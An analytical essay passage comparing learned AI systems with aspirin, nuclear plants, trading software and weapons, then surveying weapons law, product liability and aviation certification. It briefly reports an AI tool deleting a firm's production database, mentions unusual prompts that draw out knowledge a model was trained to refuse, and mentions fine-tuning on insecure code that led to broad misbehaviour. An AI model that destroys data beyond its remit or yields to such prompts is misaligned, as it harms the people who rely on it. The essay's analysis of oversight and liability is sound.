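Each step at Knight Capital makes sense on its own, but together they caused the disaster. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

Perrow called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. He called it tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few chances to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom stops the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow argued that systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants, will sooner or later have accidents that nobody foresaw. He called these accidents "normal" because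 they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room lamp showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took this to mean the valve was shut. Other instruments led them to believe that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 parts form 4,950 pairs. They also form 161,700 groups of three. Adding a safety device doesn't always help, because the device can also interact with the other parts.

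Perrow offered no exact way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes his theory hard to test. Some of his "unforeseeable" accidents also look foreseeable. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented Knight's loss. Unforeseen accidents in complex systems are probably inevitable, but a particular accident may still have been preventable.

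Perrow's theory applies to learned systems as well as to the technologies he studied. An AI agent with access to a company's email, files and bank account is a complex part connected to many others, and it acts quickly. Holding its payments for an hour for approval loosens the coupling, even if no one understands the agent.

### What a programmer can do that a trainer cannot

The Therac-25 and Knight Capital failures show that people can't always predict what conventional programs will do, and also how programmers learn from a failure. Investigators reproduced the Therac-25's editing fault, traced it to particular instructions and explained why the program failed whenever an operator typed quickly. Their explanation also applied to hospitals and patients that nobody had tested.

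People who train models can often trace a fault to the data or the reward, as OpenAI did with the goblins. But they usually can't identify the weights responsible, predict from those weights which other requests will bring out the fault, or change only those weights.

Suppose that a model's tendency to mention goblins is *w*₁ + *w*₂, and its tendency to make jokes is *w*₂ + *w*₃. The developer wants to lower the first by 1. Training lowers the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ by 0.5 each, because both affect goblin mentions equally. This unintentionally lowers the tendency to make jokes by 0.5 as well. An engineer who knew both formulas would lower *w*₁ by 1 and leave *w*₂ alone, but nobody has the formulas for a real model with billions of weights. Developers can protect the model's ability to make jokes by including examples of good jokes in the training if they think to do so in advance.

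A programmer can also remove an ability completely. A program with no instructions for sending email, and no way to acquire them, can't send email. But training a model to refuse a request often leaves the knowledge in its weights, and an unusual prompt may bring it out.

The programmer's advantage shrinks as programs grow. Nobody at Knight Capital clearly understood the whole system, and a repair that looked sensible made things worse. Developers can also put a learned model inside a conventional program that limits which files the model can open or how much money it can spend.

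### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2019) writes that people take on intellectual debt when they accept an answer that works without finding out why it works. He adapts the term from programmers' "technical debt", which refers to hasty changes that save time now but make a system harder to maintain later.

Zittrain's main comparison is with drugs. According to its label, nobody knows how modafinil keeps people awake. Drug companies have long tried out substances on animals, tested the promising ones on people and left the explanation for later. Taking on this kind of debt can be sensible, as borrowing money can. Researchers eventually worked out how aspirin works, and he thinks it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown.

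Relying on things we can't explain becomes more dangerous as they accumulate, because they can interact. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, far too many to test. Doctors can guess which combinations to worry about if they have a theory of how each drug works, but otherwise they often discover a bad combination only after patients have taken it.

Zittrain expects machine learning to make the debt much larger because it brings this way of working to almost every field that has data. Drug discovery was slow, and regulators examined the results. A learned system can produce unexplained answers about photographs, loans, tornadoes or a patient's chance of surviving the year, and it produces them faster than anyone can work out the reasons. Because the answers are usually right, people stop checking them and build them into other systems.

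The output of one system then becomes the input of another. Zittrain's example involves two booksellers on Amazon in 2011, who were using simple pricing programs to sell the same book about flies. One seller set its price each day at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $100 book passes $1.7 million after 41 rounds, about what the cheaper copy cost when a biologist noticed it. Neither program was built with machine learning, and either would have been harmless alone. Learned systems, whose rules nobody can read directly, could interact in much less obvious ways.

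He also worries about who will find the missing explanations. Companies hold much of the data and may be satisfied with answers that make money, while academics who want to explain those answers lack access to the systems. He proposes a public record of where people rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers can start with the riskiest. Explanations are unnecessary for low-risk uses such as pizza recipes, but a hospital should want one for a system that recommends treatment.

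Engineers design an AI system's training procedure but not the weights it produces, so they have to study the finished model afterwards, much as pharmacologists study a drug. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI's Hidden Unpayable Intellectual Debt* points out that people discover drugs but design and build AI, so it is strange for AI to need explaining afterwards. This difference weakens the comparison, but less than it seems to, because engineers don't design the weights themselves.

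A bigger problem is that "debt" suggests that a full explanation exists and that somebody could eventually supply it. Aspirin works largely by disabling one enzyme, which can be described in a sentence. A complete account of why a language model wrote a particular paragraph might be too long for anyone to read. In that case, people could explain only the behaviour that matters most.

### What makes learned systems easier to study

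Neuroscientists can record only a tiny fraction of a brain's cells at once, whereas anyone with a model's weights can read all of them and record every number the network calculates as it answers a question. Amodei encourages neuroscientists to join the field partly because data on artificial networks are much easier to collect.

Researchers can also repeat an experiment on a language model under exactly the same conditions, which is impossible in medicine. A doctor who gives a patient aspirin cannot see how the same headache would have developed without it. Medical researchers therefore compare large groups of people and hope that the differences between them average out. A researcher studying a language model can make two identical copies, fix the order of the calculations, and change one word in the prompt for one of them. Any difference in the output then comes from that word, and the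 researcher can run a million such experiments without harming anyone.

Finally, researchers can change a model's internal activity and observe the effect. Amodei reports that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet more than 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Researchers have also traced simple chains of reasoning. When a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activates a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, and then one for Austin.

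So far this access has given researchers more data than understanding. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most about 3% of them. Outsiders can't examine the weights of most leading models at all. Still, pharmacologists, who had far poorer access to the human body, needed 72 years to learn how aspirin works, and researchers have had far less time than that to study large language models.

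### Differences of degree and of kind

The answers for each technology look like this:

| Technology | Mechanism known at first? | Limits on what it can do | Can people find and repair a fault? | Do copies fail together? | Tasks of its own? | Can makers forecast the next version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | No | Effects on one body | They can restrict its use | Rarely, since patients differ | No | Poorly |
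| General anaesthesia | No, and only partly now | Effects on one body, under supervision | They can avoid or treat bad reactions | Rarely, since patients differ | No | Dose yes, rare reactions no |
| Breeding | No | Biology | Slowly, over generations | Yes, in uniform crops | Yes, in animals | Average of measured traits |
| Castle Bravo | Mostly | It could only explode | Cause of the error still uncertain | Single device | No | Poorly in 1954 |
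| Comet | Yes, but engineers misjudged the stresses | Mechanics | Yes | Yes, as they age | No | Fairly well |
| Conventional software | Yes, step by step | Whatever the code and its connections allow | Usually, if they can reproduce it | Yes | Only those that people wrote | Functions yes, errors no |
| Learned systems | Training yes, result no | Mainly the access people give them | Sometimes, with side effects | Yes | Increasingly, as agents | Loss yes, abilities poorly |

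Taken literally, Amodei's claim that this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology is wrong. People sold aspirin, anesthetized patients and bred animals while knowing less about how these worked than AI developers know about their systems today. His claim is much more accurate if limited to machines and software, whose makers usually knew how they were meant to work.

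Most of the other differences are matters of degree. Conventional programs also have faults that testing misses and nobody manages to trace, and identical copies of them fail together. Forecasts of a new model's abilities are poor, as are forecasts of whether a new drug will work.

Learned AI systems may differ in kind from earlier technologies when they combine unknown workings, a wide range of action, exact copying and the ability to carry out long tasks by themselves. None of the earlier technologies in the table combines all four. A drug whose workings are unknown can affect only the body it enters, but an opaque language model can respond to any request that people can put into words and, as an agent, act on whatever it can reach. Animals also act for themselves, which makes them hard to recall, as Kerr's bees show. But people cannot quickly make many identical copies of a trained dog,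 and a dog cannot write software or read a description of its enclosure.

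## How weapons law, liability and aircraft certification treat unpredictable machines

Commanders, courts and aviation regulators have to make decisions about learned systems before researchers can explain how those systems work. They decide whether an army may launch a weapon, who pays for an injury and whether an aircraft may carry passengers. Most of their rules are older than modern AI, and nearly all of them involve some test of what people can foresee.

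### Weapons that nobody can aim

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that helped to create the Geneva Conventions, has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2021. It defines these as weapons that select and attack targets by themselves after a person has switched them on. The weapon compares sensor data with a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes when the two match. The user doesn't know which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

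In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to government experts in Geneva, the organisation proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also proposed a ban on those that attack people directly, and limits on how armies may use the rest. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from 2025, bases the ban on unpredictable weapons on the existing law of war:

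1. The law forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.
2. To direct a weapon or limit its effects, its users must be able to predict those effects with reasonable certainty.
3. Some autonomous weapons work in ways that prevent this.
4. Using such a weapon is therefore "tantamount to blind firing", which the law already forbids.

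The ICRC wants a treaty anyway because governments disagree about what the existing rules require.

Commanders must also judge whether an attack is likely to cause excessive harm to civilians, and they can't hand this duty to a machine. Before using an autonomous weapon, they have to judge every strike it might make, anywhere in its area of operation and for as long as it is active. The ICRC thinks they can do this only if they strictly limit where and for how long the weapon operates, and what it can target.

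Learning makes the problem worse, especially if the weapon keeps learning after launch, because it may then use force in ways its user never considered. Lawyers must review a new weapon before an army adopts it, and again after any change that affects how it works. A weapon that kept learning could need a new review every time it learned something about choosing targets. The ICRC concludes that weapons with machine learning, and some swarms, are likely to fall under the ban.

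That is a strong argument against weapons that learn in the field, but it applies less clearly to a network with fixed weights, whose behaviour people can measure even if they can't explain it. The ICRC also doubts that a commander could rely on probabilities to anticipate what a swarm will do. Yet gunners rely on probabilities all the time. Suppose that half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aiming point and that the misses follow a bell curve in every direction. The share that lands more than *r* metres away is then

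2^(−(*r*/50)²)

which is 6% at 100 metres and 0.2% at 150. The gunner can't predict where the next shell will land, but knows how far from a hospital to aim.

The better objection is that nobody knows how likely a learned weapon is to err. An image recogniser's errors depend on what is in front of its camera, which an enemy can choose, whereas a shell's scatter depends mostly on physics and changes little from day to day. The ICRC similarly says that deception and jamming make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime.

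### Three kinds of predictability

Holland Michel (2020) distinguished three meanings of "predictable" for military AI systems in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research. A system has technical predictability if it performs as consistently in use as it did in tests. It has operational predictability if people can anticipate its individual actions. Predictability of effects concerns the consequences, such as who gets hurt.

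Weapons law had to deal with unpredictable effects long before machine learning. A landmine has high technical predictability, since it explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. Its effects are unpredictable, though, because nobody can know who will step on it ten years later. The ICRC calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. Governments first tried to contain the danger with fences, monitoring and time limits, and in 1997 most of them agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

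A warship's automatic anti-missile gun is the reverse case. Its officers can't predict which missile it will target first or exactly when it will fire, but on an empty stretch of sea they can be confident that it will hit only missiles. The effects of the same gun are much less predictable in a harbour near an airport.

The ICRC's proposal sensibly concentrates on effects, and it covers how people use a weapon as well as its design. This makes the proposal harder to apply than a ban on a type of object, because the same gun would pass at sea but might fail in the harbour. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a later summary of the institute's work, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) warn that predictability varies with the surroundings and with how well the operators understand the system, and that it cannot be measured in the same way everywhere.

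*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) argues that a focus on predictability is unlikely to prevent awful outcomes. It maintains that engineers can make autonomous weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour, and that the failings are human. A perfectly predictable weapon can still hit a crowded market if somebody sends it there, which is a reason to have other rules alongside a predictability requirement. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon.

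### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on new rules.

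The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), from the newsletter of an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft text called on governments to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions. The Swiss president of the conference confirms that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

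The result is a two-year mandate under which, according to Anews, government experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could still be a binding protocol. But the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that governments did not commit to binding rules, which the UN Secretary-General had wanted by the end of the year.

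Most accounts name Russia and the United States as the main opponents of a binding treaty, and ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) adds Israel. The position of some other countries is less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying a Guardian report, lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also reports that European and NATO countries supported a new protocol or were open to one. More than 100 countries asked for new law.

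The experts can start from what Human Rights Watch (2026) describes as "elements for an instrument", which their group has already drawn up. For now, each government decides for itself whether a weapon is too unpredictable to be legal.

### Who could have foreseen it?

Outside war, the usual question after an accident is who should pay. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* that a victim may have to prove that somebody was careless, that a product was defective, or only that a danger somebody chose to create resulted in harm.

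In negligence cases, which concern harm caused by carelessness, courts generally make people pay only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, but the person need not have been able to foresee exactly how it would happen. In 1958 workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy was playing with one of the lamps when it fell down the hole and exploded, burning him severely. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in his favour in 1963 because it was foreseeable that a lamp could burn a child, even though the explosion was not foreseeable.

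Soon afterwards, judges in London rejected an injured factory worker's claim. A colleague had knocked a cover into a bath of molten chemicals, and a reaction nobody knew about made them erupt shortly after. A splash was foreseeable, but the judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. The outcome of such a case can therefore depend heavily on how broadly the court describes the accident.

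An American judge, Learned Hand, put the test for carelessness into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss. Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance each year of destroying records worth $100,000, and a backup costs $500. The expected loss is $2,000, so a company that makes no backup is negligent. It doesn't need to know when the agent will fail or why.

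In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict how it will behave. The maker of a learning machine gives it a way of learning, but its later behaviour also depends on what it encounters. If neither the maker nor the user can predict that behaviour, neither is responsible for the harm it causes. Matthias called this a "responsibility gap". He thought society would have to live with the gap or give up such machines, and he didn't consider giving them up realistic.

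Matthias requires too specific a prediction before holding someone responsible. The workmen in Edinburgh could not have predicted the explosion, but they could have taken the lamps away. Someone who releases a machine without precautions, knowing that it will sometimes fail, can be blamed for that choice. Spazian and colleagues describe the same difficulty as a paradox of "known unknowns". It may be impossible to hold people responsible for a technical fault that they could not specifically anticipate, yet all autonomous systems fail, which is itself a reason to anticipate harm.

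This reply closes much of the gap but not all of it, because a developer who knows only that "the system may fail somehow" can't tell which precaution to take. Before 2025, a company that fine-tuned a model on insecure code could plausibly have said that nobody expected broad misbehaviour to follow, but it could not plausibly say so today. The gap is widest for new kinds of failure and shrinks as people publish research on them.

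### Paying without fault

The law can also impose strict liability for creatures that nobody fully controls, which means a court can order someone to pay without deciding that they deserve blame. In England, the keeper of a tiger generally has to pay if it mauls somebody, however strong the cage was. The victim doesn't have to show that the keeper could have foreseen the escape, so the responsibility gap matters much less in practice.

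Strict liability can also lead to the same precautions as Hand's formula, without a court having to estimate the probability of a loss. A company that has to pay for every lost record expects to lose $2,000 a year without the backup, so it spends $500 on one.

The European Union applies a form of strict liability to defective products. In 2024 it adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive explicitly states that software, including AI, is a product. The victim must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

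Under the directive, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to go on learning after its sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, whereas under Matthias's argument that ability would have excused the manufacturer.

Proof is still a problem. Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined hypothetical accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools, and found that even an expert with access to the training data and logs could struggle to show what had gone wrong. They recommended making proof easier for victims, which the directive does. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect, or that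 the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that what they need to prove is likely.

One of the manufacturer's defences also depends on foreseeability. The manufacturer isn't liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member countries may limit this defence. In 1995, under the old rules, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the same defence in a case about an exploding mineral-water bottle. People already knew that reused bottles could have dangerous flaws, even if no inspection could find every one. A court might reject the defence for the same reason if an AI developer knows that models have hidden faults. But the German case concerned a flaw in one bottle, whereas every copy of a model has the same weights, so a fault in them looks more like a design fault.

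The directive also leaves out many losses that AI can cause. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not the loss of data that people use for their work. If an AI tool deleted a European firm's production database, as happened to Jer Crane's firm, the firm would have to rely on its contract or prove negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but abandoned it in 2025.

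### Tracing every line of an aircraft's software

Regulators examine an airliner's software before it flies, because compensation after a crash would come too late for the passengers. They can't rely on testing alone, since nobody can run enough tests to demonstrate the extremely low failure rates that aviation requires. DO-178C, a 2011 standard that American and European regulators accept, therefore sets out how developers must write and check the software. The strictest of its five levels, level A, covers software whose failure could cause a crash and has 71 objectives that developers must meet.

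The central idea is traceability. Suppose an aircraft must reverse its engines' thrust only when its wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Engineers turn this into detailed software requirements, then into code, and record which lines serve which requirement. They check that every requirement has code, and they must justify or remove any code that serves no requirement, because it may do something nobody asked for.

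Tests must then exercise the code thoroughly. At level A, they have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The rule for reverse thrust needs three tests:

| Wheels on the ground | Lever pulled | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

A decision that combines ten such conditions can need as few as 11 tests, although the conditions have 1,024 possible combinations.

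Suppose a neural network has to find the runway in a camera image. The code that runs the network is short and repetitive, and engineers can trace and test it in the usual way. A single photograph may be enough to execute nearly every line. But tracing and testing the code reveals very little about whether the network recognises runways, because that depends on the weights. No one can say which requirement a particular weight serves, or remove the weights that serve none. Engineers also can't break "find the runway" down into rules about individual pixels, which is why they trained a network.

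The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to extend the chain through the data, an approach it calls "learning assurance". It developed this approach in a series of papers, including 2024 guidance for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation.

Under this approach, developers first define the conditions in which the network is supposed to work, called its operational design domain. For the runway finder, these might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres and certain angles of approach. Developers then have to show that their data cover those conditions, record how they trained the network and test it on data they kept out of training. They also have to check the version that will run on the aircraft's computer. In flight, a monitor can detect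 when conditions leave the domain, so that the pilot or a conventional program takes over. EASA's guidance does not cover networks that continue learning in flight.

Statistics show why the domain matters. If developers test a network on *n* independent images, the chance that its measured error rate differs from the true one by more than *ε* is at most

2*e*^(−2*nε*²)

To be 95% sure that a measured error rate is within one percentage point of the true rate, engineers need about 18,400 test images. This holds only if the images come from the same mix of conditions the aircraft will meet, which engineers try to ensure by defining the domain. One percentage point is also a very large margin by aviation's standards. It may be enough for a system that gives a pilot a second opinion, but not for one that lands the aircraft alone. Proofs that cover a whole range of inputs, like those for the small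 collision-avoidance networks, can help where engineers can state exactly what the network must never do.

A domain includes only the conditions that somebody thought to list. A monitor can detect low visibility, but it may not detect that a row of greenhouses beside the airport looks like a runway.

### Prohibit, pay or restrict

Of the three fields, aviation treats learned systems as the most novel, because its old certification method can't be applied to a model's weights. Liability law has needed smaller changes, mainly to what counts as a product and how victims prove their case. The ICRC bases its proposed ban on rules that apply to every weapon, and regards machine learning as an especially difficult example.

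The same network could be subject to weapons law, product liability and aircraft certification. Suppose it recognises vehicles in 99% of images and nobody can explain why it fails on the rest. In a weapon used over a city, each error might kill civilians, and the ICRC's proposal would ban its use there. If a delivery drone using the network fails to recognise a parked car and lands on it, the manufacturer can pay for the repair. Regulators might approve an aircraft that uses the network to spot vehicles on the runway, but only in daylight and with a pilot watching.

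Compensation is a reasonable answer when money can make up for most of the harm and the company can afford to pay. A company worth $1 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so liability gives it much less reason for caution than the harm would justify. Restricting the conditions of use works when somebody controls those conditions, as air traffic controllers and airlines largely do. Armies have much less control over a battlefield, which strengthens the case for a ban, but a ban needs the agreement of the countries that most want the weapons.

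The ICRC would allow the more predictable autonomous weapons to be used against military objects, but only for limited periods, in limited areas and away from civilians. These limits resemble an operational design domain, and the ICRC (2019) had already pointed to the strict requirements for autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars.

General-purpose language models fit all of these rules badly. People can ask them anything, so developers can't list their conditions of use as they could for a system that finds runways. Much of the harm they may do, such as financial losses from bad business advice or the loss of company records, falls outside product liability. Developers and users can still restrict what a model can access, and these limits apply whatever the user types.
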